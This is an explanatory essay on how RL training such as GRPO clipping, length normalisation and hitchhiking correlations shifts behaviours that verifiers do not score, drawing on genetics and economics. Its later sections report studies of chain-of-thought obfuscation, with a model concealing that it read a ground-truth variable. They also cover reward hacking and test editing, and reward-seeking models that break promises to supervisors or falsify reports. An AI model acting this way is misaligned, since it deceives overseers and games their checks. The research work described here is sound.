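GRPO usually takes several gradient steps on each batch of rollouts. In these runs a batch held 1,024 rollouts and each step used 128 of them, so by the later steps the policy had changed since generating the rollouts. Clipping limits how far it can move during these steps. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be a token's probability when the model generated the batch and $\pi$ its probability now. With a clip range of 0.2, the limits are $0.8\,\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $1.2\,\pi_{\text{old}}$. Once $\pi$ exceeds the upper limit, rollouts with positive advantages stop pushing it up, and once it falls below the lower limit, rollouts with negative advantages stop pushing it down. Rollouts can still push $\pi$ back towards the range between the limits.

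Under random rewards, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average inside the band. Outside it, clipping removes one side, and Shao and colleagues derive what remains:

$$\text{expected push on } \pi \;\propto\; \begin{cases} +\mu & \text{if } \pi < 0.8\,\pi_{\text{old}} \\ 0 & \text{inside the band} \\ -\mu & \text{if } \pi > 1.2\,\pi_{\text{old}} \end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is the probability of a positive advantage times its average size.

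In their example, a token with a probability of 0.85 has a band from 0.68 to 1.02. Since no probability exceeds 1, its increases are never clipped, and it can only be corrected upward, after falling below 0.68. A token with a probability of 0.02 has a band from 0.016 to 0.024, so a rise of just over 0.4 percentage points triggers a downward correction. The next batch sets new bands around the new probabilities, so small gains for the likely token can add up. Over many batches, the policy would concentrate on what it already tended to write.

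The same example suggests that the push might be weak, because clipping has no effect on the likely token unless its probability drops by a fifth within eight small steps.

Shao and colleagues tested this idea by disabling clipping in three ways: deleting it from the loss, enlarging each step to use the whole batch, or shrinking the batch to fit one step. With one step per batch, $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{old}}$ whenever the update is computed, so the clipping limits have no effect. With clipping on, code reasoning increased and the average probability of the model's tokens rose. Without clipping, the average probability stayed roughly constant, and none of the main comparison runs reproduced the increase in code reasoning over 650 steps.

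However, the runs with one step per batch also made an eighth as many updates, which could by itself slow any change. Removing clipping from the loss avoids that problem, but those runs were erratic across random seeds, and some still reached high accuracy.

In 2025 Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared whole algorithms by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards. Accuracy stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, which are designed to follow the true policy gradient. GRPO raised accuracy with one seed and lowered it with another, which looks more like a large random walk than a reliable improvement.

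The second experiment used a simple policy, with no language model, that chose between two options with the same average reward. GRPO shifted the policy towards whichever option it had preferred at the start. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, showed no such tendency. GRPO differs from REINFORCE in more than clipping, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Clipping is the likelier explanation, though, because under purely random rewards the normalised advantage averages zero for every rollout, so normalisation alone produces no expected shift.

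### Why accuracy rose

The dispute over these results mixes two questions: why the model scored better and why it wrote more code. The increase in code explains only part of the better score. Before training, 60.9% of the model's answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. If these rates had stayed fixed while the share of answers with code rose to 95.6%, accuracy would have reached about 59.5%, which accounts for a little under half of the measured gain. In a more direct test, Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every answer by proposing to use Python, and its accuracy rose by 15 points to 64.4%.

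Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark released later, the rate was zero for both models. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems. It improved steadily with correct rewards but did not reliably improve with random ones.

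This is strong evidence of contamination, but the arithmetic test changes several things at once. Its answers are long decimals, and whatever habits help on competition problems were less useful there. Part of the gain on MATH-500 may also have come from recovering performance lost to the official chat template, the fixed wrapper around each prompt, rather than from memory or reasoning. The untrained model does much better without the template, and Wu and colleagues found that training on random rewards mostly brought it back to that level.

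In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (ICLR 2026), Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject both clipping and contamination as explanations of the gain. In their runs with the same settings, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. They also saw gains on a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose accuracy without clipping rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps before the gradients exploded. The Llama model is an imperfect counterexample to contamination, though, because they report that its base and teacher models are also contaminated on MATH-500.

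They propose that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. Suppose 12 of 16 rollouts are correct. Under true rewards, the correct rollouts' rewards, each measured from the group average, sum to $12 \times (1 - 0.75) = 3$. Random rewards misassign some of that credit, and the formula that Chen and colleagues derive for the expected loss gives

$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G} = \frac{12 \times 4}{16} = 3,$$

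where $n_c$ is the number of correct rollouts and $G$ the size of the group. The expected loss equals the whole of the original credit, whatever the value of $n_c$, so on average random rewards give correct answers no net push. The variance of the loss does shrink as a strong model approaches perfect accuracy, which may be why its training curves are smoother. It doesn't explain why they go up.

### Why the habit moved

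Contamination answers the first question but only partly answers the second. A memorised solution may well contain Python, but that alone doesn't explain why training makes the solution more likely when the reward is random. Wu and colleagues explain this by clipping, which they say amplifies answers that the model already finds very probable. On MATH-500, by their account, those are the memorised answers. They disagree with Shao and colleagues about what clipping amplifies.

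Chen and colleagues dispute this mechanism. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the training objective is at least 17 times the size of the correction from the upper clipping limit. They conclude that clipping has too small an effect to provide a learning signal.

However, the calculation compares typical sizes, and under random rewards the larger term is noise that averages to zero. Suppose the correction always pointed in the same direction and was 1/17 the size of the noise. After $T$ independent contributions, the noise would have grown to $\sqrt{T}$ and the correction to $T/17$, so the correction would exceed the noise after about 290 contributions, or within three steps of 128 rollouts. The real correction may be far smaller or less consistent, since 17 is only a bound on sizes. The bound therefore doesn't show whether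 clipping matters.

Shao and colleagues' own measurements suggest that clipping affects at least one unscored property, the policy's entropy. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell steadily under random rewards with clipping and rose without it. The fall fits their prediction that clipping concentrates the policy on outputs that were already likely, even if accuracy didn't follow. The upper clipping limit is probably the main cause. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* found that the lower limit raises entropy and the upper limit reduces it, which makes the many unlikely tokens that clipping holds down more important than the single token at 0.85.

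Random rewards can change entropy even without clipping. The first-order covariance equation predicts no change, but Chen and colleagues' second-order expansion gives a small expected change proportional to the square of the step size. For a policy with two options, entropy tends to fall if the more likely option has a probability below 0.824 and to rise if it is above. Gradient noise similarly moves weights towards flatter regions even though it averages zero.

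The first version of *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al.) proposed clipping as a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism to future work, but the abstract as revised in February 2026 presents clipping as the explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, still lists as open whether clipping explains the gains in accuracy, because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The evidence that clipping favours common habits is stronger than the evidence that it improves mathematics, but it comes from few runs. A decisive experiment would train with many seeds, with and without clipping, keep the number of updates equal, and count the answers that contain code.

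Clipping is unlikely to have started the loss of boxed answers. It is biased towards behaviors that are already common, so if nearly every answer is boxed, it would tend to preserve the boxes. It could contribute to the loss only after something else had made unboxed answers the majority.

### Dividing by length

GRPO has another bias, which random rewards can't reveal. Its standard objective averages over the tokens of each rollout, so a rollout $y_i$ contributes

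$$\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}),$$

where $|y_i|$ is its length in tokens. Take a group of four solutions, two right and two wrong, with one of each at 200 tokens and one of each at 800. The advantages are +1 and −1, and the weight on each token is:

| Verdict | 200 tokens | 800 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.00500 | +0.00125 |
| Wrong | −0.00500 | −0.00125 |

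The verifier gives both correct solutions the same score, but the update reinforces each token of the short one four times as strongly as each token of the long one. It also penalizes each token of the short wrong solution four times as strongly as each token of the long wrong one, so correct answers tend to get shorter and wrong answers longer. If the four solutions start out equally likely, the two effects cancel and the average length stays at 500, so a researcher who plotted only the average could miss the bias.

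*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRPO's division by response length artificially lengthens responses, especially incorrect ones. The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO, removes this division and also the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always or almost never solves. In a group of eight responses, the standard deviation is 0.33 if one passes and 0.5 if four pass, so the same difference in reward counts about 1.5 times as much in the first group. Habits specific to very easy or very hard problems therefore have more influence on the update. Neither change corrects every distortion. Gupta and Joshi cite a later finding that comparison within a group underestimates advantages on hard prompts and overestimates them on easy ones.

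If the reward were a coin flip, short rollouts would have positive and negative advantages equally often, so dividing by length would create no net bias. The bias appears only when some rollouts are really better than others. An algorithm that causes no drift under random rewards may therefore still be biased in ordinary training. The ICML 2026 lay summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random-reward runs as diagnostic controls. They are useful for that, but they can detect only biases that arise even when the reward carries no information.

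Dividing by length could favour dropping a box, but only very slightly. Removing five tokens from a correct 500-token solution raises the weight on each remaining token by about 1%. Wrong solutions without a box are also discouraged about 1% more, which cancels the advantage if right and wrong solutions are boxed equally often.

### Mutation bias

Mutation can similarly push a trait in one direction without selection. A random mutation is much more likely to break a working gene than to repair a broken one. As long as the gene helps its carriers survive, selection removes most of the broken copies. Once the gene no longer helps them survive, broken copies accumulate and the trait decays.

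If a fraction $u$ of working copies break in each generation and a fraction $v$ of broken copies regain their function, the share $p$ of working copies changes on average by

$$\Delta p = -u\,p + v\,(1-p),$$

and settles at $v/(u+v)$. When breaking is ten times as common as repair, about 9% of copies still work in the long run. Selection plays no part in the result, and neither does the starting share.

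Mutation bias and clipping bias can both move a property that makes no difference to success, though strong enough selection overrides both. Mutation pushes the share of working copies towards the same equilibrium whether the share starts above or below it. Clipping, if Shao and colleagues are right, makes whatever is already common more common, so two models trained with the same algorithm could drift in opposite directions if they started with different common behaviours. In the Price equation, mutation bias belongs to the transmission term. That term is zero for properties of the text, so clipping bias has to act through the selection term and is counted as selection, even though the reward doesn't depend on the property.

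## Hitchhiking: unscored properties carried along by rewarded ones

Outputs that pass a verifier usually differ from those that fail in more than correctness. Training can then make a property more common just because it appears more often among the passes, even if the verifier never scores it. This resembles genetic hitchhiking, in which a gene spreads because it is inherited along with a beneficial one.

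### A neutral gene beside a useful one

Maynard Smith and Haigh (1974), in *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene*, calculated how much a favourable mutation changes the frequency of nearby gene variants as it spreads. In their simplest model, the mutation appears in one individual. A second gene nearby on the same chromosome has two variants, A and a, which make no difference to survival. The mutation happens to appear beside a. Its carriers leave $1+s$ descendants for every one that the others leave, so as the mutation spreads, a becomes more common and A becomes rarer.

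Recombination, the exchange of segments between paired chromosomes, is all that can rescue A, because it sometimes puts the mutation beside A instead. If this separates the two genes with probability $r$ per generation, the difference $D$ between A's share among non-carriers and its share among carriers shrinks as

$$D_n = D_0\,(1-r)^n.$$

The outcome therefore depends on how fast the mutation spreads relative to how fast the association decays. In a population of $N$ individuals, A's final share is approximately $(r/s)\ln N$ times its original share, as long as that factor is small.

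In a population of a million with $s = 0.1$ and $r = 0.001$, the mutation needs about 145 generations to reach half the population, and by then recombination has removed 13.5% of the association. In the exact calculation, A keeps 13.4% of its original share. If recombination is five times as frequent, A keeps about half. Charlesworth (2008), in *A hitch-hiking guide to the genome*, says that $r/s$ must be substantially less than 1 for hitchhiking to have much effect.

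Maynard Smith and Haigh also compared hitchhiking with random drift. In a population of $N$ individuals, drift takes about $N$ generations to halve the chance that a neutral gene still has both variants. For a million individuals, $s = 0.1$ and a low overall intensity of selection, they estimated that repeated hitchhiking would take about 49,000 generations to do the same, compared with about a million for drift. In a population of 100, hitchhiking would take about 6,550 generations and drift about 100. Charlesworth calls the estimate rather crude, but the contrast also applies to language models. A larger batch of rollouts reduces the noise in an update but not any real correlation between a property and the reward.

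### The Lande equation

Many traits vary by degree and depend on many genes at once. The standard equation for them, which Reeve, in *Predicting long-term response to selection*, credits to Russell Lande's work of 1979, is

$$\Delta \bar{\mathbf z} = \mathbf G\,\boldsymbol\beta.$$

The vector $\Delta\bar{\mathbf z}$ holds the change in each trait's average over one generation. The matrix $\mathbf G$ holds the traits' heritable variances on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* defines each entry of $\boldsymbol\beta$, the selection gradient, as the change in fitness from changing one trait alone.

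Suppose a verifier scores the first trait and ignores the second. Both have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.5. The selection gradient is 0.2 on the scored trait and 0 on the unscored one. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix}\Delta \bar z_1\\ \Delta \bar z_2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\ 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.2\\ 0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The unscored trait moves half as far as the scored one, even though no selection acts on it. A biologist who measured only the unscored trait would see it change steadily and might well conclude that it was useful.

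For outputs of a language model, the Lande equation is the covariance equation with the advantage broken down by trait. Write the advantage as $A = \beta_1 h_1 + \beta_2 h_2$ plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with both properties. The covariance that moves the second property is then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(A, h_2) = \beta_1\operatorname{Cov}(h_1, h_2) + \beta_2\operatorname{Var}(h_2).$$

The first term is the part carried along, and the second is the property's own effect on the reward. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* uses the same split to separate direct from indirect responses in the plant *Brassica rapa*. The two terms can also cancel. In the example, the second trait would not change if its selection gradient were −0.1, so a property that stays constant may still be under selection pressure.

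Walsh (2016) warns in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection* that such predictions, which rely on variances measured at the start, are usually accurate for a few generations but lose essentially all their power once selection has substantially changed the population. The features that Soubki and colleagues tracked soon levelled off, which fits this pattern.

### Three ways to carry a property along

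The simplest way this happens in a language model is that the unscored property occurs in the same samples as the rewarded one. If solutions that start by defining their variables pass more often, training makes that start more common, along with whatever the model tends to write after it. The toy policy of Soubki and colleagues worked this way, with a label that never entered the reward.

Unscored properties can also drift because training gives credit to whole rollouts. Suppose one rollout in eight solves a hard problem. In GRPO, the successful rollout has an advantage of +2.65 and each failure has −0.38. If the successful rollout opened with an unusual phrase and later found a substitution that made the problem easy, every token in it receives +2.65, including those in the opening phrase, because the verifier cannot identify which step mattered.

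If the phrase makes no difference to success, this undeserved credit averages out over many batches. But successes on a hard problem are rare, and the model may first learn the substitution as something that follows that phrase. The phrase then does predict success, because the model uses the substitution more often after it, so the credit it gets in later batches no longer averages out. Similarly, Maynard Smith and Haigh's mutation arises beside a particular variant by chance, but the variant's later spread is systematic. Recombination corresponds to the model learning to use the substitution after other openings too.

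Hitchhiking could explain why Singh and colleagues' models lost their boxes with some random seeds and not with others, which neither sampling noise nor clipping explains well. In some runs, an early successful solution may have happened to lack a box. As training reinforced whatever made that solution succeed, it would also have made unboxed answers more common. To test this conjecture, one could compare how often boxed and unboxed solutions to the same problem passed in the training steps just before the boxes disappeared.

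The remaining route is through shared parameters, which let an update change behaviour on prompts that training never sampled. Even within one rollout, an update to how the model answers can change how it reasons beforehand.

### One format out of three

The first two routes are hard to study in most published models because outsiders don't know which habits the models learned before reinforcement learning. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch. Besides general mathematical text, the training data included up to three sets of worked problems, each with a recognizable format. TinyGSM solutions are Python functions that always have the same name, OpenMathInstruct1 solutions put code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 solutions use ordinary prose.

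They then trained the models on GSM8K, grade-school word problems, mostly with PPO, the clipped algorithm that GRPO is based on. The verifier checked only the final answer, but the models still moved towards a single format. A 150-million-parameter model that had seen all three sets was writing almost only TinyGSM-style code before the end of its first pass through the problems, and its accuracy rose most during the same period.

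The format that came to dominate was not always the most common one at the start. One small model had been trained on TinyGSM once and OpenMathInstruct1 four times. At first, 62% of its answers were in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but it switched to the TinyGSM format within the first pass.

A simple calculation shows how a format can take over completely. Earlier, a property levelled off at its share among passing outputs, because training could move probability straight from wrong solutions to right ones. A small model can't easily do that for problems it doesn't know how to solve, but it can quickly learn to begin every answer with a function definition. Suppose that it chooses between two formats, that $q$ is the share of one, and that the two formats pass at rates $a_1$ and $a_2$. To first order, each step changes the log-odds of that format by

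$$\Delta \ln\frac{q}{1-q} \approx \eta\,(a_1 - a_2).$$

If answers with the format pass 40% of the time, other answers pass 20% of the time, and $\eta = 0.1$, the format grows from 30% of answers to 99% in about 270 steps. Its share levels off below 100% only if the two pass rates become equal.

The verifier doesn't score the format in this case, but writing code probably helps a small model get the arithmetic right, so the format raises the reward indirectly and isn't strictly a hitchhiker. Details that come with the format, such as the function's name, are better candidates. In a model trained on TinyGSM alone, Zhao and colleagues saw outputs settle on one style of quotation marks around the docstring, the comment that describes a Python function. The style can't change what the function returns, but it may have spread along with better solutions. Random drift and the clipping in PPO could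 also have made one style dominant.

Two results don't fit the idea that the initially better format wins. When the researchers doubled OpenMathInstruct1 to eight passes, the model began with a similar mix of formats, and its TinyGSM answers were still more accurate. But this time it settled on OpenMathInstruct1, and its accuracy fell. The billion-parameter model trained on all three sets settled on prose, which was initially its rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM. That model ended up more accurate than the small one, perhaps because prose became the better format during training. As Walsh's warning suggests, a correlation measured at the start can wrongly predict which format training will favor.

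The training procedure also affected how completely one format took over. With GRPO, the models again converged on one format, but less smoothly, and accuracy often collapsed temporarily. Expert iteration, which repeatedly collects correct solutions and retrains the original model on them, shifted the mix of formats only mildly. Zhao and colleagues suspect that returning to the original model each time preserved the mix. In PPO, raising the KL penalty tenfold preserved some prose answers, with about the same final accuracy.

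### A penalty on the answer that changes the reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before their final answer. Developers who want to read it for signs of misbehaviour have reason not to train on it directly, because a model penalized for what it writes there may hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026) shows that scoring only the final answer can still change the chain of thought, an effect the paper calls feedback spillover.

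*Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, an earlier account of the experiments by lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025), describes the basic test. The researchers used REINFORCE to train Qwen3-4B on puzzles, rewarding correct answers and subtracting a penalty for certain content in the final output. In one puzzle, the model had to work out which objects would activate a detector, and the penalty applied to the word "detector". The word also became rarer in the chain of thought, and in some runs disappeared from it, even though no part of the reward was based on the chain of thought.

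In another puzzle, a script checked the model's answer. The researchers added a random number to the expected answer, so the model could succeed only by altering the script or reading the answer from its `GROUND_TRUTH` variable. After they penalized the phrase "ground truth" in the output, the phrase almost disappeared from the chain of thought as well. The model kept reading the variable and solved the task as often as before.

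The policy gradient shows where the two routes come from. For a prompt $x$, let $c$ be the chain of thought, $o$ the final output, $R$ the task reward and $P(o)$ the penalty. The expected update is

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(R-P(o))\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(c\mid x)\bigr] + \mathbb E\bigl[(R-P(o))\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(o\mid x,c)\bigr].$$

In the first term, the penalty on the output also trains the chain of thought. If reasoning that avoids the word "detector" tends to lead to an output that avoids it, training reinforces that reasoning. The researchers call this conditional spillover. It is close to active pressure, because mentioning the word in the reasoning lowers the expected reward. The second term trains the output, but the same parameters $\theta$ also produce the chain of thought, so a habit learned for one can appear in the other. This hitchhiking through shared parameters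 is called parametric spillover.

Each route has its own remedy. Reward targeting deletes $P(o)$ from the first term, so the penalty trains only the output. "Mind and face" uses two models with separate parameters, one for the reasoning and one for the output. The researchers tested both remedies in three environments, averaging over ten runs each.

| Task and model | Penalized in the output | Result with both remedies |
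|---|---|---|
| Puzzle with a checking script, Qwen3-8B | Mentioning the script, or reading its code | No spillover, and the reward stayed high |
| Factoring the derivative of a polynomial, Qwen 14B | Writing out the expanded derivative | Most expansions returned to the reasoning, at the same reward |
| Questions with the answer given in a hint, Qwen3-4B | Mentioning the hint | Mentions about as frequent as without a penalty, but the reward fell close to zero |

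The paper's abstract describes the remedies as a Pareto improvement in monitorability and task performance, but this holds for only two of the three tasks. On the questions with hints, either remedy alone also kept the reasoning informative but lowered the reward. The polynomial task is weaker evidence of concealment than the other two, because the model stops writing the expanded derivative, which changes the reasoning itself rather than hiding part of it.

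In a comment on the note by lukemarks and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah listed reasons for caution. The cheating takes little or no reasoning, so the model can do it without its chain of thought. There is only one task, the sabotage makes cheating necessary for any reward, and the penalty comes about as close to judging the reasoning as it can without looking at it. He also pointed out that in the runs where another language model judged the outputs, the pass rate was 11 percentage points lower with the penalty than without it, while the judge's penalty, computed on the chain of thought, fell from about 0.32 to 0.13. That could mean that rewards which encourage concealment are uncompetitive, or that the penalty partly worked as intended and reduced the bad behaviour.

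One of the researchers accepted the caveats but replied that training had been short. In one run four times as long, the judge's penalty on the chain of thought fell to 0.05 and the pass rate reached 87%, above the 82.6% average of the shorter runs. A single run isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the lower pass rate was temporary.

Tomek Korbak, another commenter, suggested that training with single-word penalties may just lower the weights that make the word likely anywhere, in the output and the reasoning alike. That would still be hitchhiking, but of a shallow kind that provides little evidence about more complicated forms of concealment. The runs with the judge are better evidence for those, because in them the model often claimed that it couldn't see the checking script while reading it in the same turn.

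### Misbehaviour that follows from cheating

Because parameters are shared, training on an answer can change much more than the reasoning before it. Reward hacking, which means getting a high reward by exploiting the check instead of doing the task, may lead to such wider changes. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied it in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites that study as evidence that rewarding such unintended behaviour can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also behaves badly on prompts quite unlike those it trained on.

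Such training rewards the hack but not bad behaviour on other prompts, which never appear during training. The wider misbehaviour must therefore be a side effect of learning the hack, and its extent depends on what the model associates with hacking.

Inoculation prompting, which the Anthropic team also studied, changes that association. The training prompt presents the hack as acceptable or even requested, so exploiting the check no longer goes against the instructions. According to Højmark and colleagues, this narrows the gap between intended and rewarded behaviour and partly prevents the wider misalignment. The verifier can give the hack the same score under either prompt. In terms of the Lande equation, the new prompt reduces the covariance between hacking and other bad behaviour without changing the selection gradient on hacking.

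This reading fits the result but goes beyond it, since nobody has measured such a covariance directly. Inoculation prompting is also an incomplete remedy. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dubiński and others, *Conditional misalignment*, in which it could still lead to undesirable generalization. The title suggests that the bad behaviour may remain but appear only in certain contexts.

### Siding with the grader

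Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied whether reinforcement learning makes a model more reward-seeking. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the automatic process that scores its outputs, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In an example from a companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned about this and returned 4.

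Reward-seeking is usually invisible, because a model that follows the grader acts the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The team therefore made the grader's and developers' preferences conflict. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which described the grader as rewarding one coding style and OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the two copies then write different code, the size and direction of the difference show whose preference the model follows.

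Describing only the grader's preference would not have been enough, because a change in style could have been an attempt to please the user. In preliminary tests, models often inferred that if one authority wanted a style, the others did too.

The styles were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. The team applied the method to four checkpoints of an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They tested every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, producing 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew from the early to the late checkpoints. Pairings without the grader changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints just learned the documents better, since that should have widened the gaps in those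 pairings too.

They then replaced the coding styles with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. The model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds it needs that tool to complete its assignment. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
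| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise almost as often before seeing any of the documents, so by default it behaved as if the grader wanted the task done. The gap widened in the same way in a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

The trend comes from a single training run. It was strong on short Python tasks and on the promise test, but weaker and more mixed on coding problems combined with ethical dilemmas and on more realistic programming exercises. The method also assumes that fine-tuning on the documents changes only the intended beliefs, an assumption the team did not check on a broad range of unrelated prompts.

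It's unclear whether this disposition hitchhiked or was itself rewarded. Højmark and colleagues suspect that it is useful, because keeping track of the grader is a good strategy under almost any reward function. But a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model produce the same outputs and get the same reward where the verifier rewards exactly what the developers intended. In those environments, training doesn't select for reward-seeking itself. Reward-seeking can itself increase reward only where the two policies differ, for instance where the instructions are vague or the tests are easy to cheat.

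Evidence from models trained to cheat fits both explanations. Redwood Research had trained two open models on coding tasks in which they learned to edit the unit tests. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to these models and measured how much each one followed the grader's supposed preference when choosing between two ways of building a list in Python. For gpt-oss-120b, the average difference rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the version that cheats. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models that learned this specific exploit had also become more sensitive to the grader in general. Learning the exploit may have increased that sensitivity, or the sensitivity may have helped the models find the exploit.

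An intervention would separate the two, and Anthropic has reported something close to one. According to Højmark and colleagues, the system card for Claude Fable 5 describes steering the model's internal activations away from its representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This suggests that representing the grader helped the model earn reward in its training environments, although steering can also damage other abilities. Nobody has reported the same test on the o3 checkpoints. On present evidence, reward-seeking probably earns some reward wherever graders can be exploited, and shared parameters then spread it to harmless choices such as quotation marks.

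The answer affects what would stop it. New training tasks could break a mere correlation with success, but a real effect on the reward would last until developers fixed the graders. Højmark and colleagues point out that even a perfect grader might not remove it, because a reward-seeker that correctly anticipates the grader behaves well during training, leaving nothing for the update to correct.

### When hitchhiking stops

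A property stops hitchhiking when it no longer correlates with success. In genetics, recombination gradually breaks the correlation, and in a language model the correlation breaks as the model learns to succeed without the property. Once a useful substitution works equally well after any opening, the phrase that first came with it has no further advantage. Developers can speed this up by adding tasks on which the property does not predict success.

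Hitchhiking also stops when the reward saturates. A favourable mutation can't make linked variants more common once every individual has it, and GRPO produces no update when all rollouts in a group pass. With eight rollouts per problem, about 66% of groups are all correct at a 95% pass rate, and about 92% at a 99% pass rate. But developers often respond by moving to harder problems, and new differences between passes and failures can then make the same property drift again, possibly in the other direction. A fixed reference policy can also limit how far a property drifts.

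Ending the hitchhiking does not undo the change. Maynard Smith and Haigh distinguished neutral variants from variants that selection maintains at an intermediate frequency. After a useful mutation sweeps through, a maintained variant returns to its equilibrium unless the sweep eliminated it. The probability of elimination is roughly $e^{-Nr}$, which for 1,000 individuals is 37% at $r = 0.001$ and under 1% at $r = 0.005$. A neutral variant has no equilibrium to return to, and neither does an unscored property that nothing else in training holds in place. Both stay near the level where the sweep left them and drift at random from there.

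## Active pressure: unscored properties that cost reward

If a property itself lowers the reward, training pushes against it for as long as outputs with less of it earn more. The same property can also hitchhike on a rewarded one. In the earlier two-trait example, selection on the scored trait alone carried the unscored trait up by 0.1 per step. Now give the unscored trait a cost, with a selection gradient of −0.15:

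$$\begin{pmatrix}\Delta \bar z_1\\ \Delta \bar z_2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\ -0.15\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.125\\ -0.05\end{pmatrix}.$$

The pressure against the unscored trait outweighs the hitchhiking, so the trait declines. The scored trait improves by 0.125 instead of 0.2, because outputs that do well on it also tend to have more of the unscored trait, which lowers reward. If the correlation between the traits later disappears, the unscored trait falls by 0.15 per step, three times as fast, even though its effect on reward hasn't changed.

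### How a shared budget creates a cost

A property that the verifier doesn't score can still lower the reward if it uses up something the rewarded behaviour needs. Tokens are the clearest example. Training runs usually cap the length of a rollout, and a solution that reaches the cap before giving its answer fails. A length reward, like the one under which two Qwen3-4B runs stopped boxing their answers, penalizes every token, even below the cap. Effort can be used up in the same way, since reasoning about whether a question makes sense doesn't go toward solving it. A small model may also lack the capacity to fully maintain two skills, though that is much harder to measure.

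A token cap lowers reward only when solutions reach it. Suppose a model writes a 100-token summary in plain language before each final answer, with a cap of 1,000 tokens per solution. Early in training, the rest of the solution averages 500 tokens, with a standard deviation of 100. Almost no solution reaches the cap, with or without the summary, so the summary has almost no effect on reward.

Later, the developer moves to harder problems and the average length rises to 850 tokens. If lengths follow a bell curve, 31% of solutions with a summary now exceed the cap, compared with 7% of those without. If every finished solution is correct, the pass rates are 69% and 93%. By the equation for two competing formats, with $\eta = 0.1$, the summary would fall from 90% of outputs to 10% in about 180 steps.

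Training pushes against summaries as long as solutions without one pass more often. The push would stop if the developer raised the cap, or if the model learned to solve the problems in fewer tokens. A researcher who measured the covariance only in the early phase would have found nothing wrong. But the example is invented, and clear measurements of such a switch in a language model are hard to find.

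### Paying for one task out of two

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem for employees who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. This gives the teacher a reason to prepare pupils for the test, but it may also leave less effort for encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

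A small version of their model shows when this happens. An employee puts effort $t_1$ into a measured task and $t_2$ into an unmeasured one. Each unit of effort on either task brings satisfaction worth $b$, and each unit on the measured task also brings a bonus $\alpha$. Effort costs the employee $\tfrac12 t_1^2 + \tfrac12 t_2^2 + k\,t_1 t_2$, where $k$ describes how much work on one task makes the other more tiring. The employee's best choice for the unmeasured task is

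$$t_2 = \frac{b(1-k) - k\alpha}{1-k^2},$$

as long as this isn't negative. With $b = 1$, $k = 0.5$ and no bonus, the employee puts 0.67 units into each task. A bonus of 1 raises the measured effort to 2 and reduces the unmeasured effort to zero.

The bonus's effect on the unmeasured task depends on $k$. If the tasks don't compete, $k$ is zero and the bonus has no effect on it. If work on one makes the other easier, $k$ is negative and the bonus increases effort on both. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that when the tasks compete and the unmeasured one matters, a fixed wage can be better than any bonus.

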